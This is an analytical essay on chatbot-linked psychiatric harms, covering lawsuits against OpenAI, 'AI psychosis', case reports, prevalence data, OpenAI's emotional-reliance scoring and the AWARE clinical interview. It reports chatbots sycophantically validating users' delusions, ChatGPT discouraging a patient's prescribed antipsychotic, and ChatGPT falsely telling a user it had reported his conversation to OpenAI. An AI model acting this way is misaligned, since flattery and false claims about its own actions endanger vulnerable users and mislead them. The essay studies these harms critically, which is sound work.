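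The main charge may be easier to prove than the Raines' claims. A state can generally win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, which is a wrong in the terms used earlier, without proving that the product caused a death or any other harm. The states' other claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, depends more on how ChatGPT affects people.

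The eight lawsuits are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because the states coordinated their filings and use the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix also found large identical passages in the complaints.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. It adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for purposes such as learning and finding information, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager but compatible with the states' allegations. If one teenager in 50 talked to ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest used it for nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

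### "AI psychosis" and the proposed loop

Psychosis can involve delusions (fixed false beliefs), hallucinations and disordered thinking. "AI psychosis" is a label for cases in which someone's delusions begin or worsen during intensive use of a chatbot. It is not a diagnosis, and a psychiatrist would give such a patient an existing one, such as a manic episode or schizophrenia. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call the label provisional and note that reports describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. Another drawback of the label is that it suggests the chatbot caused the psychosis. "Psychosis in a heavy chatbot user" would leave open whether the chatbot contributed.

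Some of the reported cases began with ordinary use. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Over the next three weeks, he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, grew paranoid, and had trouble sleeping and eating.

The leading explanation is a loop in which the user's beliefs and the chatbot's agreement reinforce each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, named it after a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. A user voices a suspicion, and a sycophantic chatbot validates it. The user becomes more certain and writes with more conviction. The chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so these messages make further agreement more likely. A friend might object, but a user who spends more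 time with the chatbot may see less of their friends.

Simple arithmetic shows how agreement can build conviction. Suppose the lonely man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He treats the chatbot like a sensible friend and assumes that it is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. If he counts each reply as fresh evidence, each agreement doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whatever the truth was, its replies gave him no evidence and he should still think the chance is 10%. This explains how confidence in a mistaken idea can grow, but it does not fully explain a delusion, which typically persists despite overwhelming evidence against it.

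Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. This is useful evidence about how a chatbot responds to paranoid text but much weaker evidence about people, because a model imitating a paranoid person may be easier to sway than a real one. The team had also instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the agreement came from those instructions.

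### A case with several possible causes

A case from London shows how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role in a psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. His partner and a friend brought him to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. The behaviour followed an event where he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he had been talking intensively to ChatGPT about what he saw as a spiritual awakening.

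The man gave the doctors a transcript. Some of the replies were sensible, such as advice to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But most strongly supported his grandiose ideas. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply suggested that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". Others played down the possibility that he was manic, even after he had reached hospital, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed.

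The case involves at least three outcomes, and the evidence that ChatGPT contributed differs for each.

| Outcome | Evidence that ChatGPT contributed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| He became manic | He talked to it at length during the episode | He had just taken several drugs, and the conversation began after he took them |
| He became surer of his awakening | Its replies affirmed his beliefs, and he later said that it had amplified them | Grandiose beliefs are typical of mania, and he had barely slept |
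| He refused olanzapine | Its replies discouraged the drug, and he cited this advice when he refused | People who don't recognise that they are ill often refuse treatment, and he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted chatbot use |

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and describe any contribution from ChatGPT as speculative. The evidence against ChatGPT is strongest for the man's first refusal of olanzapine, because the advice was specific, his refusal matched it, and he gave it as a reason.

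The doctors detained him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had lessened. But he also accepted olanzapine after admission, took sleeping pills, received psychological treatment and had no access to recreational drugs, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped. Relapses can be just as ambiguous. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 26-year-old woman who believed she was communicating with a dead relative through a chatbot. Her symptoms came back when she continued to use it, but she had also stopped taking her medication.

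The man in London later entered the same prompt into a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor. This is only one prompt, but it is some evidence that a safer reply was feasible. It is relevant to whether ChatGPT left him worse off than a more responsibly designed chatbot would have.

### Whether chatbots can cause a harm, and whether one did

*General causation* is the question of whether something can cause a kind of outcome, and *specific causation* is whether it did so in a particular person. Someone can believe that chatbots sometimes push people towards suicide and still doubt that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, or any other particular death.

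Case reports can sometimes establish general causation. In 1961, doctors learned from them that thalidomide, a sedative taken by pregnant women, was linked to limb malformations that were otherwise very rare. Occasionally a single case is persuasive on both general and specific causation. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man who developed paranoia and hallucinations after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is a known cause of such symptoms, and doctors can measure it in the blood. But suicide and psychosis are common in people who have never used a chatbot, and no blood test can show whether a conversation contributed.

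Good population data would help with both questions. If heavy chatbot users develop psychosis at *R* times the rate of otherwise similar people, then roughly (*R* − 1)/*R* of their cases would not have occurred without the heavy use. That is one third if *R* is 1.5 and two thirds if *R* is 3. Plaintiffs in US civil cases must show that a claim is more likely true than not, so some courts have looked for a rate that is at least doubled. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *R* for chatbots.

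The details of a case may still persuade a jury, for instance a transcript in which a hesitant user acts soon after a particular reply. The chatbot also does not have to be the only cause. In California, a company can be liable if its product was a substantial factor in a death, even if the person was already depressed, though generally not if the death would have happened anyway.

Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so a man who sends a chatbot 500 messages in a night may be doing so because he is already manic. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Timestamps can help show which came first. If the man's sleep collapsed a week before his messages multiplied, the illness probably did. Even when the conversations came first, something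 else may have caused the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Some of the chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, and she had gone the past week with cold symptoms and no sleep.

### Thirty-six cases in the news

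*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examines 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric crisis linked to chatbots. The articles were found through Google News and published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 (57.4%) reported a suicide. The abstract describes this figure as a percentage of cases, but it is a percentage of articles, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times.

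The articles gave readers little help in judging the cause. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. The main evidence was most often chat logs or screenshots, and it was a police or medical report in only one case. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Lawsuits give reporters documents, names and a clear story, so harms that lead to litigation are more likely to become news.

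Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 (90.5%) reported a death. Selective news coverage could produce a figure this high even if chatbot-related crises rarely killed teenagers. Suppose chatbots had played a part in 20 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal crises among teenagers. If newspapers covered every death and one in 1,000 of the non-fatal crises, they would report 20 deaths and 2 non-fatal crises. About 91% of the reported cases would be fatal, compared with about 1% of all cases.

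News reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who could have become cases. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At the worldwide rate, about 72,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year, so reporters could find many people who had used ChatGPT before they died even if it were harmless. But if ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and national statistics would probably not reveal them.

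Adding up published cases can make the evidence look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as covering 35 clinical cases, but they count publications, including a survey of 1,004 students and the review by Chung and colleagues. Another publication concerns a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions who killed someone and then himself. He is almost certainly Soelberg, so a reader who combined lawsuits, news stories and journal articles could count him three times.

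### Searching psychiatric records in Denmark

Medical records avoid some of these problems because they also cover patients who neither died nor sued. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study, led by Aarhus professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard, that screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. His team searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers judged that the notes on 38 of these patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to ease loneliness or understand their symptoms.

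The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the team searched, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. Østergaard calls the findings the tip of the iceberg. However, the team also counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, which may have inflated the number. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radios and televisions, and a patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on them might still be ill without it. The figures of 38 and 32 also do not show that harm is slightly more common than benefit, since staff have more reason to record a problem than a pleasant conversation.

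Mentions of chatbots in the notes became more frequent over the period. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also says the study does not show that chatbots caused the patients' problems.

### Acting before the population data arrive

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes collecting better data. Clinicians would report suspected cases as they arise, patients could consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the reports and transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions and self-harm. With enough participants and a comparison group of similar people who did not fall ill, this could begin to show how common such harms are and which conversations precede them.

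Companies could also run trials of safeguards, which raise fewer ethical problems than trials that test for harm. OpenAI could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users a year before the other half. By the rule of thumb used for the companion trials, detecting a 10% fall in suicides over that year would require about 18 million people per group. OpenAI has enough users for this, but it would also need access to death records.

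Results of this kind could take years, and if chatbots are causing deaths, more people will die in the meantime. Østergaard argues that enough is already known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He wants governments to regulate them instead of leaving companies to decide whether their own products are safe. He points out that social media spread worldwide 20 years ago, but countries have only recently begun to regulate its effects on young people's mental health.

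As with any question of inductive risk, how far this argument goes depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Users lose very little when a chatbot is prevented from advising a psychiatric patient against prescribed medication. Cutting people off from their companions could do more harm, since some users credit a companion with ending their suicidal thoughts. Even a safeguard that seems obviously right, such as ending every conversation about suicide, may do harm. Morrin compares a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes. Nobody has shown that the same is true of chatbots, but the rule could leave some people alone when they are most at risk.

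## Moderation: how OpenAI defines and scores emotional reliance

Companies have to decide how their chatbots should treat users who become attached to them long before there is good data on how attachment affects people. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond differently in conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, involve suicide or self-harm, or suggest emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains the method and gives the company's assessment of how well the update worked.

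OpenAI's method has five steps. The company maps how conversations could do harm, then tries to measure this using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, for instance by adding reminders to take a break during long sessions. Finally, it measures again to check whether the changes worked, and makes further changes where they didn't.

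Most of this work relies on detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. The Taxonomy of Relational Risks classifies what users do and what happens to them. OpenAI's guides also describe how the chatbot should and should not reply, and the company uses them to train and score the model. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the guide. If the guide were wrong about what helps lonely people, the score would still go up as training spread the mistake to millions of conversations.

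The experts are the main protection against such mistakes. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with this work. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others gave general advice. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model.

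### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning use, such as signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. Turning to ChatGPT for comfort is not enough to count as emotional reliance, so the term means something closer to emotional overreliance. The attachment must also harm other parts of the user's life, which makes the definition similar to the clinical threshold of functional impairment. It would include the lonely man who no longer sees his sister, but not the widower who chats at one in the morning.

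A transcript rarely shows the harm, so a reviewer or a program has to infer it from remarks in the conversation. The announcement gives only one example of such a remark, in which a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people.

In OpenAI's sample reply, ChatGPT says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations and that it is "here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says real people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words. It offers to talk at any time but adds that the user deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

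This is a reasonable reply in several respects. It doesn't scold the user, diagnose them or end the conversation, and the closing question might reveal something important, such as a bereavement or bullying at school. The advice also has some support from the trial in which texting a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. But the reply uses two features that make companions engaging, simulated feeling and constant availability, and the closing question keeps the user talking to ChatGPT. It also assumes the user has people to turn to. Someone who has just explained that their family mistreats them may find it hurtful to hear what real people can offer.

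Anthropic has a comparable rule for Claude but uses a different test. Under its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" are acceptable. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

The two rules would often lead to similar replies, but not always. Suppose the lonely man has thought carefully and prefers his chatbot to keeping up a tense relationship with his sister. Under OpenAI's rule, the lost relationship still counts against his use, while Anthropic's test seems to allow it. Anthropic's version gives more weight to the man's own values, which matters if he is an adult and knows what he is giving up. It is also harder to apply, because Claude has to guess what he would think on reflection,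 and a man who depends on a chatbot may not be able to judge well whether he should.

### What 0.15% of weekly users means

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The company calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and because the behaviour is so rare, the false alarms could outnumber them.

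The wording is also looser than the line in OpenAI's guide. "Potentially heightened" attachment need not be exclusive or have harmed the user, so the 1.2 million may include many people whose use is harmless. There may also be little evidence about each person. Together, the two percentages imply that flagged users send, on average, a fifth as many flagged messages in a week as the average user sends in total. If the average user sends 25 messages, that is five flagged messages, which is little evidence that someone's relationships are suffering.

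The weekly figure does not show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if the same people were flagged every week, to nearly 8%, if different people were flagged each week. Attachment tends to last, so the yearly share is probably nearer the lower figure, but OpenAI could settle this by publishing a yearly count.

The 0.15% figure measures something different from Common Sense Media's 72%, which is the share of American teenagers who had used AI companions, so the two don't conflict.

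| | OpenAI's estimate | Common Sense Media's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.15% | 72% |
| People | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week | Americans aged 13 to 17 |
| Period | One week | Ever |
| Products | ChatGPT | Any AI used as a companion |
| What counted | Signs of heightened attachment | Using one at least once |
| Source | Analysis of conversations | Teenagers' own answers |

The survey's 72% measures how many teenagers have been exposed to this kind of product, while OpenAI's 0.15% tries to measure how many people show a possible sign of trouble. The 72% includes a girl who once asked a Character.AI character for advice about a friend, found it silly and never went back, whereas the 0.15% may include a retired man who tells ChatGPT every evening that it is the only one who understands him.

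Both figures are easy to misuse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* cites the 72% when arguing that the design of an AI's personality is a public health concern. The figure is a fair indication of how many teenagers such design decisions could affect, but it doesn't measure how many come to harm. The 0.15% is weak reassurance because it is averaged over all ChatGPT users, including the many who only want help with tasks such as spreadsheets. The share could be much higher among people who use it for company.

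### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI gives three results for how much better the updated model handles emotional reliance.

| Result | Compared with | Conversations | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of replies compliant, up from 50% | The August 2025 version of GPT-5 | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Automated grader |
| About 80% fewer non-compliant replies | The August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Recent real use | OpenAI's estimate |
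| 42% fewer undesired replies | GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI has since retired | Difficult conversations (507 replies) | Clinicians |

These results have different baselines, conversations and judges, so no two of them can be compared to show whether ChatGPT improved more between GPT-4o and the first GPT-5 or in October. Non-compliant replies fell by about 94% on the automated test, from 50% to 3%, while clinicians found a fall of 42%. The two figures may differ because clinicians are stricter than the automated grader, because GPT-4o was better than the August version of GPT-5, or because the two sets of conversations were different.

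How well a model appears to avoid emotional reliance depends heavily on the test. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards in which it reported that GPT-5 had meaningfully improved at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Two months later, the August version of GPT-5 scored 50% on the new test, which is consistent with the earlier claim because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail half of a harder test.

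The 50% is also partly a result of how OpenAI built the test. The company chose cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which gives the scores more precisely as 0.507 and 0.976. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, but in different ones, and a test consists of 500 conversations in which the old model failed and 500 in which it did well. The old model scores 50% on this test, and the new one scores about 97% even though it is no better overall. The choice of cases probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because OpenAI also estimates a large fall in failures in real use, where nobody selected the conversations. But the jump from 50% to 97% overstates how much improvement a typical user would notice.

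OpenAI did not give the percentages behind the clinicians' 42% reduction, so a reader cannot tell how often the new model still responds wrongly. The rate could have fallen from 50% to 29% of replies, or from 10% to about 6%. If each model supplied half of the 507 replies, the first drop would be far too large to be due to chance, but the second might well be.

More importantly, all three results describe replies, not what happened to users. If the lonely man tells ChatGPT that he prefers it to people and gets a reply much like the sample, he may phone his sister. He may also feel rebuked and move to a companion app that tells him it loves him, or answer the closing question at length and stay up until three. The reply is compliant in every case. To learn whether compliant replies make people's lives better, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to different versions and ask them some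 weeks later how they were sleeping and whom they had seen.

### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI also reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time, across the three kinds of conversation, on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. It describes this reliability as fair. How good this agreement is depends on the share of replies the clinicians judged undesirable, which OpenAI did not publish.

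The same raw agreement can give a moderate or a poor Cohen's kappa, depending on how often the clinicians object to replies. If two clinicians each objected to a share *q* of the replies at random, they would both object to *q*² of them and both accept (1 − *q*)², so they would agree by chance on *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The middle of OpenAI's range is 74% agreement. At that level, if each clinician objects to half of the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.48, which is moderate. If each objects to a fifth, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor. On a widely used scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI meant the word in that sense, its clinicians objected to between a fifth and a third of the replies.

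Even without kappa, the raw figures show that OpenAI's clinicians each objected to at least 11.5% of the replies on average, counting old and new models together. Two people who each object to 5% of replies can disagree about 10% of them at most, and these clinicians disagreed about at least 23%. The 97% compliance score means that an automated grader found 97% of ChatGPT's replies consistent with OpenAI's guide, which has to give one answer even where experts are split. It should therefore not be read as the share of replies that clinicians would approve.

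When experts disagree, the simplest solution is to ask more of them and go with the majority. This works well if each reply has a right answer and the clinicians make independent mistakes. Under those assumptions, 74% agreement implies that each clinician is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. But if the clinicians disagree about what is good for people, a vote only shows which view is more common among the clinicians OpenAI recruited.

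It would help to find out why the clinicians disagree. Some disagreements come from a vague guide, which OpenAI can fix by rewriting it. Others come from missing information. One psychiatrist might imagine the user who prefers AI as a shy student, and so want ChatGPT to encourage them to meet people. Another might imagine someone who has just left a violent husband, and want ChatGPT to listen. In such cases the best reply is probably a question, like the one that ends the sample reply. Other disagreements come from values. Two clinicians may agree on every fact about the lonely man and still differ on whether a contented life with few friends is a problem that ChatGPT should raise.

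The reasoning about inductive risk offers some guidance when experts disagree about values. OpenAI should probably drop a reply if one clinician in five thinks it could push a suicidal user closer to death, because a mistake could be fatal and little would be lost by using a safer reply. It can reasonably keep "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" even if one in five finds it slightly too warm. In both cases, the company should publish examples of the replies that divided its experts and explain which side it took. Users would learn more about OpenAI's standards from those examples than from a more precise compliance score.

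### Emotional reliance in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. The cards have covered emotional reliance since the GPT-5.1 card in late 2025. There, OpenAI defines the category as output related to unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

The October 2025 version of the main test scored a single reply in a fixed conversation. In the newer version, a program plays a difficult user over a long exchange, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. This is more realistic, since attachment develops over many messages. But the 2026 tables for GPT-5.6 no longer include the fixed test, so readers can't compare that model with the earlier 97.6% score.

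| System card | Earlier models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1: 0.857; GPT-5.2: 0.953; GPT-5.4: 0.985; GPT-5.5: 0.915 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.953; Terra: 0.976; Luna: 0.957 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.987; GPT-5.5 Instant: 0.965, then 0.988 (May) and 0.989 (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961; Luna: 0.965 |

The July figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), rise, fall and partly recover, so newer models do not reliably score better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the source of the August figures, covers updated versions of the models for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because the policies, graders and test conversations change. Sol's slightly higher score in August is therefore not evidence of progress since July.

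Small differences in these scores can matter to someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours. The August version of Sol broke the policy in 3.9% of its messages, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. If each message carried the same risk, independent of the others, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one violation with Sol and about a 20% chance with the older model. Real violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures, and ordinary users are much less difficult than the simulated ones. OpenAI also found no statistically significant difference between the two models on emotional reliance, and no increase in undesirable replies when it tried Sol with real users.

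The August card was also the first to include separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets a stricter threshold for emotional reliance. Sol scored 0.921 and Luna 0.927 on the teenage version, compared with 0.937 for the June model. These differences were again not significant.

OpenAI's voice models had more room to improve. In the July 2026 card for GPT-Live, its newer voice models, OpenAI reports emotional reliance scores of 0.91 and 0.89 on invented, deliberately difficult prompts, up from 0.72 for both versions of the older Advanced Voice Mode. The older system failed on more than a quarter of these prompts. This is worrying because Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs several times as often in voice conversations as in text, although the prompts do not show how often the older system failed with real users.

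OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both in simulated conversations and in the tests for teenagers. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their predecessors in the simulations. The card also states the rules more plainly than the 2025 announcement did. ChatGPT should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with anyone. With users it knows or predicts to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for relationships with people.

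### Criticisms of the scheme

OpenAI writes the guide, trains the model on it, runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. It also earns money from people who use ChatGPT a lot, so it has a reason to define unhealthy attachment narrowly. For example, OpenAI would count fewer users if it required harm to their relationships than if it included everyone who says they love ChatGPT.

OpenAI can reply that it asked outside clinicians to review the definitions and published their disagreements, and that no outsider has the conversations needed to do this work. It has also published unfavorable results. The July card shows GPT-5.5 scoring lower than GPT-5.4 on emotional reliance, and the August card reports a significant decline in the self-harm score. These are good reasons to think OpenAI reported the figures honestly, but they don't show that the standard is right. The company chose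 the clinicians, and some members of the group that wrote ideal replies may also have rated the model trained to produce them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in a *New York Times* opinion article that the company should have to prove its claims. Raicu discusses the article alongside OpenAI's announcement in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Adler objected that OpenAI had published the prevalence of mental health problems among its users without comparing it with earlier months. The objection applies equally to emotional reliance, because a single figure of 0.15% doesn't show whether attachment has doubled or halved since the spring.

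Adler had already read Allan Brooks's entire exchange with ChatGPT, about a million words, and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Brooks is almost certainly the man in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review whose delusion began with his son's school assignment. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of it.

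Adler then ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages, on the transcript. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built the set for the four-week trial and the study of heavy users, both summarised in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes five broad classes, such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 narrower ones, such as using pet names. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* reports that 200 messages were analysed.

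Adler's analysis supports the limited but important criticism that OpenAI had published tools that could detect this pattern but had not said that it used them to protect users. All Global News reports that the company called the MIT collaboration a valuable first step but did not commit to building the tools into its products. The percentages are harder to interpret because Adler chose a transcript he knew had ended badly. If the same software found unwavering agreement in 80% of conversations about recipes, 85% would be unremarkable, and an alert based on it would constantly flag harmless conversations. The case also mainly concerns delusion and flattery. It predates the October update, so it cannot show how the newer models would have responded to Brooks.

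A more basic problem is that OpenAI defines unhealthy reliance as a pattern in someone's life but mostly tests for it one conversation at a time. Detecting such a pattern would require tracking warning signs across conversations, and OpenAI has built a system that does this. But when OpenAI described it, the system covered self-harm and harm to others, with biology and cybersecurity mentioned as possible extensions. Leaving out emotional reliance avoids the lasting profiles that Nguyen and colleagues warn about, but OpenAI's figures may therefore never include a man whose nightly conversations are all pleasant and within policy.

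Outside testers can reach very different conclusions from OpenAI's. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated OpenAI's new mode for teenagers an "Unacceptable Risk" after testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode's launch. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others failed and some got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alert reached the parent.

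OpenAI's score of 92% on emotional reliance for teenagers covers the model's replies, whereas the institute judged the whole product, including the alerts, so the two results don't contradict each other. Both organisations set their own standards for what counts as unacceptable. But the institute's testers used the product as a family would, which let them find a broken alert that a test of replies would have missed. An equivalent check for emotional reliance would let outside clinicians rate a random sample of replies from consenting users' conversations, using both OpenAI's guide and their own judgement, and then ask those users how the rest of their lives were going.

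## Clinical judgement: the AWARE interview framework

A clinician can ask about the rest of a patient's life, which tests of a chatbot's replies don't cover. Interpreting the answer is harder, because neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR, lists a disorder of companion use, and "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis either. A psychiatrist who learns that a patient talks to Replika for three hours a night has no criteria to check, and must judge from the patient's circumstances whether this is a problem.

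*The AWARE (AI Use, Why, Attachment, Reality and Risk, and Effect on Functioning) Framework* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interview to help with that judgement. The interview is designed mainly for training clinicians and produces no score or diagnosis. Not every patient needs all the questions. For example, the interviewer can stop after one or two with a student who uses ChatGPT to summarise lecture notes.

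### The five domains

The interview starts with *AI use*, meaning which chatbots the patient talks to, how often and for how long. Most of the suggested questions in this domain are about privacy, such as whether the patient has uploaded medical records or shared details about other people. Long daily sessions, or relying on AI alone for emotional support, may call for further questions. Hudon and colleagues treat the amount of use as background, not as a problem in itself.

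In the AWARE framework, *why* a patient uses AI is often more informative than how much they use it. The clinician asks what the patient finds most helpful about AI, when they choose it over a person, and what needs it meets that nothing else does. If the answer is coursework, the clinician can usually move on. If it is loneliness or a need for reassurance, the clinician should find out whether the patient is distressed, is functioning worse, or has lost other support that they wanted to keep. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association gives the example of a client with marital problems who may be using a chatbot to avoid difficult conversations with their spouse. A therapist who knows this can help the client have those conversations.

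Questions about *attachment* include how the patient would describe their relationship with AI, what it is like when they can't use it, and how they decide when to trust it and when to trust people. The clinician wants to learn how strong the bond is and what part it plays in the patient's life, without assuming it will progress through fixed stages towards dependence. Hudon and colleagues kept this domain separate because a bond can matter clinically even when the patient is functioning well. Such a patient could still be badly hurt if the company changed or closed the app.

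*Reality and risk* covers AI's influence on the patient's beliefs and the patient's safety. To explore that influence, the clinician asks whether AI has changed how the patient sees themselves, and whether it has ever responded to their beliefs differently from other people. To explore safety, the clinician asks whether the patient has talked to a chatbot about suicide, turned to one in a crisis, or changed their treatment because of one. The question about treatment would suit someone like the man in London who cited ChatGPT's advice when he refused olanzapine. AWARE does not replace a standard assessment of psychosis or suicide risk. A worrying answer should lead to one, and a patient whose answers are reassuring may still be at risk.

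The interview ends with *effect on functioning*, which covers how AI has influenced the patient's routine, work or study, relationships, sleep and treatment. The clinician looks for both improvements and damage, and weighs them against each other. For example, a patient may be coping better with anxiety but seeing less of their friends.

Nobody has yet tested AWARE. Hudon and colleagues chose the domains by reading the literature, without formally consulting clinicians or patients, and they call the domains provisional. They want researchers to check first whether the domains cover what matters, and then whether clinicians who learn the framework take better histories. Researchers could also test how often clinicians agree by showing twenty psychiatrists the same recorded interviews and asking each which patients have a problem.

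### Preferring AI to people

Hudon and colleagues warn clinicians not to assume that "preference for AI necessarily reflects pathology or predicts increasing dependence". This is sensible, because a preference depends on the alternatives as well as on the person. Someone whose family mocks his stammer may have good reason to prefer a chatbot, so it is useful to ask whether he has anyone kinder to talk to.

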